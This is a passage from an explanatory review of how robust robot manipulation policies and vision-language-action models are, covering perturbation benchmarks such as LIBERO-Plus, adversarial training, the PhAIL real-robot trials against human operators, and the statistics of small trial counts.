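With 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94% for the original bottle and from 12% to 54% for the altered one. The drop is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The plug results are more precise and are close to the simulated success rates of 25% and 45% on the same two shapes.

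### Retraining as a control

The last column of the table shows that the policy caused the plug failures. For each altered plug, Goel and colleagues trained a copy of the policy further in simulation, on both that plug and the original, and then ran it on the real arm without more training. With the same arm and gripper, success on the first altered plug rose from 9 of 40 attempts to 36 of 40.

The first policy's failure fits this reading. The altered plug turned in the gripper when it touched the socket, and the policy had no suitable response. The search had used anchor points to preserve the shape of the connector, so the plug could still fit the socket.

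Each retrained policy recovered on the altered plug it had practised on, but Goel and colleagues report no result for a policy retrained on one altered plug and tested on the other, so the recovery does not show general robustness to shape. Retraining may also have worsened performance on the original plug. In simulation, the success rate on the original fell from 96% to 87.5% for the policy retrained on the first altered plug, although Goel and colleagues describe performance on the original as preserved. On the real arm, it fell from 90% to 85%, a difference of only two attempts in 40.

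None of the grasping results has this control. The altered bottle and screwdriver may have had good grasps that Contact-GraspNet missed, or they may have been hard for any parallel-jaw gripper to hold. The same doubt applies to the 22 simulated objects and the drawers. *AdvGrasp* didn't test whether another grasp would hold its altered objects, and the thimble test is the closest thing to a control for the Berkeley cubes. A simulator could easily settle much of this by trying thousands of grasps on each altered object. If the best of them worked as well as the best grasp on the original, the failures would be due to the policy rather than the new shape.

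Success with one kind of gripper is also weak evidence of success with another. Berkeley AUTOLAB's *Dex-Net* page reports that a suction planner achieved 99% precision on objects with sharply curved surfaces when given their shape, position and mass. Precision here is the success rate among only the grasps that the planner predicted would succeed.

#### Training on many shapes

A developer could also train on altered shapes from the start. *Function-Preserving Data Generation for Zero-Shot Real-to-Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (2026) describes a tool in which a person marks the parts of an object that matter for the task, and the program reshapes the rest. For example, it can curve a wrench's handle while leaving the part that grips the bolt unchanged. This resembles adversarial training on images, except that the new shapes aren't chosen to make the robot fail. The method depends on the person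 marking the right parts, since a handle that looks irrelevant may be where the gripper holds the tool.

Recent policies for handling cloth still have serious trouble with changes in its shape. In *FabricBench* (2026), a set of simulated tasks, researchers kept the fabric, its appearance and its range of positions the same and changed only how deformed it was at the start. For all but one of the policies that could do the task at all, success fell much further than it did after changes in appearance. At one of the more deformed starting states, no policy flattened a piece of silk in more than 2% of rollouts. Badly crumpled silk is also harder for a person to flatten, so these drops again reflect both a weakness in the policies and a harder task.

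### What people do with a poor first grasp

People pick up the Berkeley shapes easily with their bare hands, according to Futurism's *Hot Potato*. This is partly because they choose better grasps. Ken Goldberg, who leads the Berkeley work, says in Science News Explores' *Easy for you, tough for a robot* that people tend to use "robust grips", which work despite small errors in seeing or moving. A toddler stacking blocks grips the flat sides, where a centimetre's error does no harm, and avoids the corners.

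People can also correct a grasp after contact. In the 1980s, the physiologists Roland Johansson and Göran Westling had people lift a small object between finger and thumb, and varied how slippery its surface was. People squeezed only slightly harder than each surface required. If the object began to slip, they tightened their grip automatically within about a tenth of a second. When an anaesthetic numbed their fingertips, they were much worse at adjusting their grip to the surface.

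Touch therefore lets a person estimate friction, which a depth camera can't measure. A planner like Dex-Net has to assume a range of friction before the fingers close and then carries out its chosen grasp, whereas a person can start with a rough guess and correct it during the lift. Tightening the grip works when the current squeeze is too weak for the object's weight, but not when the grasp axis lies outside the friction cone. In that case the person has to move the fingers to a better pair of points, or add a third finger or the palm. A parallel-jaw gripper can do only the first.

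Soft fingertips reduce the need for correction. On a shallow pyramid, a fingertip spreads over the peak and presses on several slopes at once, which helps stop the object from twisting. A thimble removes this advantage and dulls touch, but doesn't affect the person's judgement or experience. People wearing thimbles struggled with the altered objects, which suggests that much of the human advantage on these shapes comes from the hand. A soft fingertip isn't always enough, though. In *Why It's So Hard for Robots to Get a Grip*, a Fast Company reporter describes pinching a lumpy Dex-Net object between thumb and forefinger, as a gripper would, and dropping it immediately.

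These observations about people are much weaker evidence than the plug experiment. Johansson and Westling did not use shapes designed to defeat a grasp, and neither *AdvGrasp* nor *Geometric Red-Teaming* tested people on its altered objects. A proper comparison would give people and the robot the same two fingertips and count how often each dropped the object, with and without a sense of touch.

Robots are beginning to get some of the same feedback. *TactileLab* (2026) simulates fingertip sensors that detect how the contact surface stretches sideways, an early sign of slipping. Policies trained only on capsule-shaped objects in simulation handled real cubes, and the touch signal helped most where the contact surface changed abruptly, as at a cube's edge. In another test, a two-armed robot whose policy had trained only with a rigid simulated cube followed the movements of three real objects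 that differed in shape, softness and surface. The change from capsule to cube is far larger than the shape changes that made the plug policy fail, but nobody chose it to make the robot fail.

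## Simulated tests that shift the camera, the light or the robot's starting pose

A robot can also fail when the object keeps its shape and only the view changes, or when the arm starts slightly to one side. Researchers have done most of these tests in simulation, because on real hardware someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. The policies they test are mainly vision-language-action models (VLAs).

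### How a VLA learns a task

Developers usually start with a model that already handles pictures and text, then train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, often with a person at the controls. For each moment t of a recording, the training program feeds in the camera images oₜ and the instruction l, and adjusts the weights θ to make the recorded movement aₜ more probable:

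$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, l)$$

OpenVLA, a widely used open model, represents movements as symbols, much as a language model represents words. It divides the range of each part of a movement, such as how far the gripper travels sideways, into 256 steps and gives each step its own symbol. Its developers first trained it on more than 970,000 recordings from many kinds of robot. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, instead learns to turn random noise into a smooth sequence of movements. Both models then go through a second, shorter round of training on demonstrations of the tasks the robot will do.

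This kind of training rewards a policy for matching the recording, regardless of why it matches. If the bowl is in the same place in every demonstration, a policy that always reaches for that place scores as well as one that locates the bowl.

### Why LIBERO scores passed 95%

LIBERO, the most widely used test for VLAs, has 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies the layout, the Object suite varies the object to pick up, and the Goal suite varies what the robot has to do while keeping the objects and layout the same. Tasks in the Long suite have more steps. LIBERO was designed to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to another, but VLA developers generally train on demonstrations of these tasks and then test on the same ones, with 50 rollouts per task.

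Each test scene in LIBERO has the same instruction, objects and background as its training scene, and the objects' starting positions differ by amounts too small to notice (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *LIBERO-PRO*). Other simulated benchmarks have a similar flaw because they train and test policies in the same artificial scenes (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *RobotArena ∞*). A LIBERO score of 95% therefore describes how a policy performs in scenes nearly identical to those it trained on.

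### Ten models and seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, kept the LIBERO tasks and changed one thing at a time:

- **Camera:** the fixed camera moves up to twice as far away, swings 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turns on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees.
- **Starting pose:** the arm's joint angles change by 0.1 to 0.5 radians (about 6 to 29 degrees).
- **Instruction:** a language model rewords it, so that a plate might become "the flat surface used for holding food".
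- **Light:** its colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
- **Background:** the table, walls or floor get a new texture.
- **Noise:** blur, fog or the distortion of patterned glass degrades the image.
- **Layout:** extra objects appear, or the target object moves or turns.

They generated 14,000 altered tasks and tested ten models on them. The table gives success rates in percent. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA with a second camera on the robot's wrist. The version marked "w" lacks that camera, and the version marked "m" was trained on all four suites together.

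| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, w | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, m | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
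| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

Fei and colleagues summarise their results as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. This holds for π0, UniVLA and the OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera when the fixed camera moves, and for π0 when the arm starts in a different pose. The standard OpenVLA-OFT never fell below 37%. "Modest" also understates the change when the camera moves up to 75 degrees around a table. A person would still recognise the scene, but nobody measured how well a person could teleoperate the robot through the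 displaced camera.

The failures after a camera move suggest a fault in the software, because moving the camera changes only the images. A new starting pose also changes the required movements, but it barely makes the task harder, since the arm could return to its usual pose and continue from there.

The wrist camera accounts for much of the difference between models. The test moves only the fixed camera, so a policy with a wrist camera still has one familiar view. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of rollouts with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts. With both cameras blacked out, the success rate was close to zero.

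For the published benchmark, Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most models had solved, which left 10,030 tasks. Average scores on this set are therefore somewhat lower than they would be on all the generated tasks, although OpenVLA-OFT's scores changed by only a few points.

Newer models do far better on the same 10,030 tasks. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, the successor to π0. The table gives both models' results in percent, with π0.5's averaged over the four suites.

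| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 14 | 6 | 59 | 85 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
| π0.5 | 69 | 80 | 87 | 96 | 96 | 89 | 88 |

The most dramatic figures from 2025 are out of date for the best models. These models still do worst when the camera moves. On the Long suite, π0.5 succeeded in only 49% of rollouts after a camera shift.

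### Memorised positions and unread instructions

Rewording the instruction did less harm than most other changes. To test whether this reflected good language understanding, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction. It did about as well as before on the Object suite, but much worse on the Long suite. When they named a different object from the same scene, such as butter instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero. In nearly all the rollouts they examined, the robot still picked up the original object.

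*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) explains how a policy can do this and still succeed. The target is at the centre of the scene in five of the ten Object tasks and at the top right in the other five. The researchers used only two instructions for all ten tasks, "pick up the cream cheese" when the target was central and "pick up the alphabet soup" when it was at the top right. Four models kept success rates of 86% to 99%, though the instruction named the wrong object in most tasks. All four scored zero when the targets were anywhere else. The models had learned to reach for two places and used the instruction only to choose between them.

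Rewording the instructions left OpenVLA-OFT at 99.0% on the Object suite but cut it to 53.2% on the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share the same objects and layout and only the instruction distinguishes them. The policy apparently uses the instruction when the scene doesn't identify the task, but performs poorly when the wording is unfamiliar. Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore language completely is therefore too broad.

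In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, and the gripper still closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still fetched the salad dressing. The second result counts less against the policy than the first, because a policy trained only on demonstrations of completed tasks has been given no examples of declining to act.

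The study also measured how far an object could move before the policy failed. Success rates for OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, which is probably 20 centimetres, while π0.5 kept working until about 0.4. These are large moves for a tabletop, but they would hardly make the task harder for a person. The study's headline result, a fall in success from above 90% to 0.0%, comes from moved objects and altered tasks. New colours, rewordings and backgrounds reduced success much less. Even π0.5 succeeded only 38% of the time on the Goal suite after objects moved, so its 88% for layout in the table above partly reflects gentler changes, including many that only add clutter.

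### How small errors grow

Because each movement affects the next camera image, a policy's errors can build up. Suppose a policy makes a wrong movement with probability ε at each of T steps, and after the first one it is in a situation that no demonstration covers, so that it stays wrong until the end. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon T^2$$

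With ε = 0.001 and 200 steps, that is 20 wrong steps. A policy that recovered within five steps would make only about one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, give this quadratic growth as one reason policies trained only on recordings are so sensitive to errors in movement. A policy trained by trial and error makes its own mistakes during training and learns to correct some of them.

Their experiments fit the explanation. Adding random noise of 2.5% of the allowed range to π0's movements cut its success rate to 52.4%, and 5% noise made it fail completely. Shaky motors would make a delicate grasp harder for any controller, including a person, so some of that loss is not due to the policy.

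Changes to the scene can also reduce success more in combination than their separate effects would predict. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 rollouts for each pair. It succeeded in 57% of rollouts with the camera moved and 86% with a new background. With both changes, it succeeded in only 38%, compared with about 49% expected if the two acted independently. The interaction was statistically significant for 12 of the 15 pairs. A robot installed in a new place meets several changes at once, so tests that change one thing at a time probably underestimate how often it will fail.

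### Correcting the view with 4,096 numbers

If a policy fails when the camera moves, it may have lost track of where things are, or it may know only how to move in the scenes it practised. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, tried to separate these possibilities with π0.5. Its visual encoder, the part that processes the images, turns each patch of a picture into a list of 2,048 numbers F, which the rest of the model uses to choose movements. Li and colleagues froze the whole model and inserted one correction between the two parts:

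$$\hat{F} = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$$

Here γ scales each of the 2,048 numbers and β shifts it, with the same γ and β for every patch. That makes 4,096 adjustable values in a model with billions. The researchers set these values using one human demonstration per task, recorded from the new viewpoint.

The success rate from new viewpoints rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. Adjusting 4.7 million values in the encoder itself gave 90.8%, and adjusting 467 million across the whole model gave 90.3%. The location of the adjustment seems to matter more than the number of values adjusted. A rival method that adds about 130,000 adjustable values as extra inputs averaged 75.1% across changes in camera, light, texture and noise, below the untouched model's 83.6%.

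The correction's four thousand numbers are far too few to hold 40 new manipulation skills, so the model must have kept its skills when the camera moved. This is good evidence that the damage arises where the model turns the picture into numbers, but weaker evidence that the encoder is at fault, since a better-trained second half might have tolerated the shifted numbers. Li and colleagues don't report the obvious control, an equally small correction placed later in the model.

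The result does not mean that π0.5 finds objects wherever they are, because the test tasks were the ones in the demonstrations, with objects near their usual places. The correction could have succeeded by restoring a memorised scene. The title's claim that VLAs are "more generalizable than you think" holds for viewpoints once a person has supplied a demonstration from each new one. That takes little work if, for example, somebody has knocked a factory camera sideways. Li and colleagues also tried the encoder adjustment on a real arm with five tasks and describe consistent success, but give no success rates.

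### Training on the changes in advance

Developers can add these changes to the training data. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes, kept more than 20,000 successful ones and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. The model's success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5% overall, and from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera moved. For new starting poses, which the extra training data did not include, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

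Even the camera result is limited, because the training angles were only 5 degrees from the test angles. Li and colleagues took a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the LIBERO-Plus data and tested it from a different set of viewpoints. It succeeded in 65.2% of rollouts overall and 42.1% of those with the largest camera moves. Image classifiers trained on damaged pictures showed the same pattern.

*RobustVLA* uses a form of adversarial training. Guo and colleagues write L(o, A) for the model's error in reproducing a demonstrated movement A from an observation o, and in simplified form they train π0 to minimise

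$$L(o,A) + \max_{\|\delta\|\le 0.03} L(o,A+\delta) + \max_{\omega} L(\omega(o),A)$$

The first term is ordinary training. The second shifts the demonstrated movement by the small amount δ that the model fits worst, which discourages it from relying on one exact path. The third disturbs the observation, for instance by rotating the image or rewording the instruction, while the correct movement stays the same. At each training step, a selection rule favours the kind of disturbance that has recently raised the error most, with a bonus for kinds it has rarely tried. The program also adds a pixel change, found by search, of up to 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

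The table gives some of the LIBERO success rates, in percent. "Random changes" means training with disturbances to the input picked at random.

| Disturbance | π0 | Random changes | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 93.8 |
| Rotated image | 73.3 | 85.9 | 94.4 |
| Confusing instructions | 79.2 | 56.7 | 80.2 |
| Constant error in movements | 23.0 | 27.6 | 42.3 |
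| Outside force on the arm | 37.1 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

The gains were large for disturbed images but small for disturbed movements. Performance under the outside force, which was not part of the training, improved by less than four points. Random changes did not improve the average, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the disturbances carefully.

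On a real arm with 25 demonstrations per task, every method succeeded in every trial without disturbances. Under disturbance, RobustVLA beat the best alternative by 65.6 points. More demonstrations helped π0, but on the one task with 100 demonstrations it still reached only 65%, compared with 95% for RobustVLA.

#### Does adversarial training make a robot safer?

Adversarial training lowered RobustVLA's ordinary success rate by half a point, compared with a drop of about eight points in clean accuracy for image classifiers. This comparison is too favourable to the robot, because its robustness was averaged over 17 disturbances fixed in advance rather than tested by searching for the finished policy's weak points. Such searches exposed flaws in many defences of image classifiers.

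An earlier study, *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), was much less favourable. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues argued from theory and from experiments on a robot that adversarial training can make a controller less safe. They described brief errors, persistent errors and errors confined to particular conditions, all of which occur without an attacker. When training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, a classifier mislabels a few more images, but a robot may hit something. Robots operate without an attacker nearly all the time, so the extra errors can outweigh the protection.

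*RobustVLA* doesn't refute this. Its method keeps the ordinary training term, and its overall success on undisturbed tasks barely fell, which is encouraging. But a success rate doesn't show whether the remaining failures became more dangerous, so anyone using adversarial training on a robot should count collisions and drops as well as completed tasks.

Deliberate attacks on VLAs work in simulation. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, a study that Zhou and colleagues cite, reports that a small coloured patch in the camera's view lowered success by up to 100% on some simulated tasks. The patch changes a few pixels too much to fit the usual limits on pixel changes, but a person can still understand the task just as easily. Attackers find such patches by search, as they did the printed pictures that fooled classifiers. Ordinary clutter did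 far less harm to most of the models in *LIBERO-Plus*.

### Adapting in the middle of a task

Some disturbances begin after the robot has started work, as when someone switches off a light. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) use the fact that many VLAs plan more movements than they carry out before planning again. The policy might plan six movements, carry out three, then look again and plan six more. The three unused movements cover the same moments as the first three of the new plan.

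If the image degrades between one plan and the next, the unused part of the earlier plan still comes from a good image. When the method detects a sudden change in the image, it treats that unused part as correct, adjusts a small set of the policy's parameters until the new plan matches it more closely, and plans again. It keeps the adjusted parameters and repeats this at each later step.

When blur or fog started partway through LIBERO's long tasks, the method raised average success from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA, a small VLA, and from 58.7% to 66.0% for the larger GR00T N1.7. SmolVLA succeeded 71.5% of the time with clear images, so the method recovered about a third of the loss. Using the plan that the policy would have made from a clear image, which a real robot couldn't know, gave 56.9%, so better targets of this kind could add little. On a real robot, average task progress (where 1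 means complete) rose from 0.49 to 0.61.

The method needs a good image to start from. It made almost no difference when the blur was present from the start. It may therefore help with sudden glare but not with a robot installed in a darker room. In that case a new demonstration, as in the work of Li and colleagues, is the better remedy.

### Successful but clumsier

A success rate also doesn't measure changes in how a robot completes a task. Higham and colleagues compared only successful rollouts, before and after each LIBERO-Plus change. They measured duration, total opening and closing of the gripper, and jerk, which is how quickly acceleration changes. In one rollout with the camera moved, π0.5 dropped the bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate, which counts as a success.

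On the Spatial suite with a moved camera, π0.5 and another recent model, VLANeXt, had nearly equal success rates. Their typical movements changed by very different amounts:

| | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Average jerk of the hand | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

VLANeXt is probably the better choice of these two for a task with glassware, although it scores slightly lower. Across 63 combinations of model, suite and change, bigger drops in success tended to go with more gripper movement, but the correlation was only moderate (0.56). These figures may understate the disruption, since the worst-affected rollouts probably failed and dropped out of the comparison.

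### General-purpose models in charge of a humanoid

General-purpose AI models have also begun to control simulated robots. In November 2026, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis released AA-Robotics-Sim, which Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Nine models each wrote and ran code to direct a virtual humanoid with three-fingered hands, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and was then tested in scenes with different layouts and lighting.

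GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5, and completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but they did far worse at grasping. No model put a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and the models placed five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher attempts. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

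This test has no score for unchanged scenes, so it measures ability in changed scenes rather than brittleness. It also has no teleoperation control, so the simulated hands may be partly responsible for the poor laundry results. The overall ranking depends on the choice of tasks too. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, by Understanding Robots, describes the same problem in another benchmark, RoboDojo. Still, all nine models were weak at grasping, and better scene understanding evidently doesn't fix this. The balance controller also matters, since Anthropic reports that today's leading general-purpose models can't control a humanoid without a pretrained low-level policy.

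### What a simulator leaves out

Simulation allows large samples, which reduce the role of chance. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that for 90% success in 1,030 rollouts, the 95% confidence interval is 88.0% to 91.8%. LIBERO-Plus has more than a thousand variants of each kind of change, so chance explains very little of its results. But they are all variants of the same 40 tasks, and a narrow interval for those tasks doesn't measure performance on any other task.

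Simulated images are also cleaner than real ones, and simulators only approximate the contact between a finger and an object. A policy may therefore fail in a simulator because of something artificial in the images, or succeed because of friction that a real bottle doesn't have. Guo's and Lee's results on real arms are some evidence that their remedies work outside the simulator, though each used a handful of tasks in one laboratory.

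Simulated tests cover only the changes their designers thought of. Understanding Robots describes a walking robot that could handle almost every floor except one high-friction textured carpet, and warehouse software that wrongly assumed people would always go to the nearest robot. Some older robots from another company occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time. None of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus would have revealed these faults. Simulated tests also don't measure how often a camera will get knocked or a light will fail in a particular building, and without those frequencies a buyer can't calculate the failure rate in use from the success rate under each change.

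## Trials on real robots, compared with human operators

Trials on a real arm avoid a simulator's approximations and allow a comparison with a person using the same gripper, but they are slow, so most published studies are small. When the startup Pantograph tested two general-purpose AI models on six robots, 160 trials took a day and a half, according to Understanding Robots.

### Four models and a person on the same arm

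PhAIL, published in May 2026, is larger than most such trials and includes a human operator. The task is ordinary warehouse work, moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries one at a time from one plastic tote to another. The robot is a single arm with a parallel-jaw gripper, a wrist camera and an external camera.

Arkhangelskiy trained four publicly available models further on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours in total, using each developer's default settings. During testing, a program chose the next model at random, and the person setting out the items didn't know which it was. This guards against unintentionally giving a preferred model an easier layout. The analysis covers about 995 episodes, including 396 in which people teleoperated the arm. An episode typically has eight items, and the model gets 30 seconds per item, or four minutes in all.

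The basic measurement is T, the time taken to place one item. From many such times comes a curve F(t), the share of items placed within t seconds. An item lost off the table counts as taking forever, so a model that loses items has a curve that never reaches 100%. The curve then gives an average time, capped at 240 seconds:

$$\text{average time} = \int_0^{240}\big(1-F(t)\big)\,dt$$

Here 1 − F(t) is the share of items still not placed after t seconds. If a robot places nine items in 20 seconds each and drops the tenth on the floor, the dropped item counts as 240 seconds and the average is (9 × 20 + 240)/10 = 42 seconds. Averaging only the successes would give 20 seconds and leave out the dropped item. If time runs out while the robot is still working on an item, the calculation uses only the fact that the item needed longer than the time observed.

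The table combines the paper's results with those in Positronic Robotics' *Introducing PhAIL*, the post that launched the benchmark. Relative speed is the human time divided by the model's time, calculated for each kind of object and then averaged.

| | Capped average time per item | Relative speed | Items per hour | Items completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, bare hands | – | – | 1,331 | 100% |
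| Person, teleoperating | 10.5 s | 100% | 330 | 100% |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 64 | 48.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 60 | 47.7% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 44 | 35.0% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 18 | 10.8% |

The best two models were about seven times slower than a person using the same arm. The launch post has a more striking headline, that the best model works at 5% of human throughput, but it compares the model with bare hands. A person who switches from bare hands to the robot becomes four times slower, and replacing that person with π0.5 makes the work about five times slower again. Only the second loss is the software's fault. (The paper's ratio is seven instead of five at least partly because its average counts a lost item as 240 seconds.)

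The models mostly failed by running out of time, which happened in 64% to 89% of episodes, depending on the model. Only 3.5% to 5.7% of items ended up outside the work area. The models fell furthest behind on the items that took longest, so the time for a typical item understates how much slower they were than a person. The operator sometimes had to stop the robot for safety, for example, when it tried to put one tote inside the other or pushed a tote off the table. Safety stops ended 12.2% of SmolVLA's episodes by one count in the paper and 18.6% by another.

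Completion also varied by object, averaging 50.3% across the models for wooden spoons, 38.4% for towels, 27.3% for batteries and 25.9% for scissors. Positronic Robotics attributes this to training data, since the spoons had 340 minutes of demonstrations and the batteries and scissors had less than half of that. The correlation between training time and items per hour was 0.96, but it is based on only four objects, which also differ in size, stiffness and how easily two fingers can hold them. No model exceeded 19% on any object in relative speed, which partly accounts for difficulty.

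These figures don't measure how well the four models could do with careful tuning, because Arkhangelskiy deliberately kept the default settings. They also cover only objects the models had trained on, while a warehouse would keep bringing in new ones.

### The 22-point loss

PhAIL is also the source of a widely repeated result about brittleness. A slide in the April 2026 talk *The VLA Reality Check* (Arkhangelsky, 2026) gives the result as a loss of 22 percentage points for GR00T "when the camera is occluded", compared with 6 for π0.5. Nobody covered the lens, although the slide's wording suggests that somebody did.

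Between episodes, the operators varied which side of the table the destination tote stood on and which side the external camera was on. When the two were on opposite sides, one tote partly hid the other from that camera. The wrist camera still worked normally. The paper's appendix gives the share of items completed in each arrangement:

| Model | Camera and tote on the same side | On opposite sides | Loss in points |
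|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 51.1% | 45.0% | 6.1 |
| GR00T | 57.8% | 35.6% | 22.2 |
| ACT | 35.6% | 31.6% | 4.0 |
| SmolVLA | 12.1% | 9.5% | 2.6 |

GR00T's 22-point drop between the two arrangements is probably real. It was tested in 69 episodes in one arrangement and 59 in the other. Even if every episode had scored either zero or full marks, which would make the averages as noisy as possible, the drop would be about 2.6 standard errors. π0.5's 6-point drop could easily be chance. The evidence that GR00T is affected by the change is therefore stronger than the evidence that π0.5 is affected less, because comparing the two models depends on the difference between two uncertain drops.

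In LIBERO-Plus's simulated tests, a wrist camera protected policies against changes to the fixed camera. GR00T also had a wrist camera in this real-robot trial, but its completions still fell by more than a third. Positronic Robotics suggests that GR00T relies heavily on the external view and can't compensate with the wrist view.

According to the launch post, a human operator wouldn't notice such changes. That is plausible for someone standing beside the table, but results are broken down by arrangement only for the four models. Breaking down the 396 human episodes the same way could settle the question.

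The relative positions of the camera and tote also affect which model performs better. GR00T leads π0.5 by almost seven points when they are on the same side, but trails by more than nine when they are on opposite sides. A laboratory that never moved its camera would have reported a clear winner, but which model won would have depended on where the camera was mounted.

### Faster than the operator, but less reliable

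According to figures quoted from the PhAIL leaderboard in November 2026, one model worked faster than the human operator (3.08 tasks a minute against 1.83) but had a lower success rate (71.2% against 94.7%).

The leaderboard almost certainly uses a different task from the spring trials or counts something else, so the two sets of results don't show that models went from seven times slower than a person to 1.7 times faster within months. In the spring, the teleoperator placed 330 items an hour, or 5.5 a minute, and completed all of them. On the leaderboard, the operator manages 1.83 a minute and fails one time in twenty. The April talk had announced both a two-armed robot and further tasks.

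The comparison within November is still informative because the person and the model presumably faced the same task. If the speeds count all attempts, the model fails about 0.89 times a minute and the person about 0.10, a ratio of nine. If they count only successes, the ratio is about twelve. Whether the faster model is the better choice depends on the consequences of a failure. If the robot can repeat a missed grasp, it loses a few seconds, but a broken jar stops the line until somebody cleans up.

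### What 63 successes in 70 attempts can establish

Suppose a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 attempts, or 90%. As NVIDIA calculates, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. The method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds the two rates at which the observed result would only just be believable:

$$\Pr(X\ge 63 \mid p_{\text{low}})=0.025, \qquad \Pr(X\le 63 \mid p_{\text{high}})=0.025$$

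In 70 attempts, a robot with a true success rate of 80.5% would have only a one in forty chance of succeeding 63 or more times, and a robot with a true rate of 95.9% would have the same chance of succeeding 63 or fewer times. These two rates are the ends of the 95% confidence interval, and they correspond to failing about one attempt in five and one in 24. A buyer deciding how many people should stand by to help would plan very differently for these two failure rates.

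Comparisons between robots are even less reliable. If a rival succeeded in 56 of its own 70 attempts, it would be ten percentage points behind, but two equally good robots would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in ten.

Seventy attempts is also a large trial for this field. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers on robot policies and found that most ran 10 to 20 rollouts per condition. None of the 13 gave confidence intervals or a paired statistical test. With 20 rollouts, a measured success rate of 70% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 48% to 86%, and narrowing that range to five points either side takes well over 300 rollouts. A Toyota Research Institute study outside the 13 ran at least 50 real rollouts per condition, with operators who didn't know which policy was running.

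Counting every item as a separate trial overstates the evidence. Items moved in the same episode share the same light, layout and early mistakes, so their results tend to be similar. PhAIL's episodes averaged 4.4 placements with usable times, which Arkhangelskiy estimates carried about as much information as two independent ones.

Recording times instead of successes gets more out of each rollout. To compare two models, Arkhangelskiy takes the largest vertical gap between their curves for each object and averages it over the four objects:

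$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o=1}^{4}\ \max_t\big|F_o^{(a)}(t)-F_o^{(b)}(t)\big|$$

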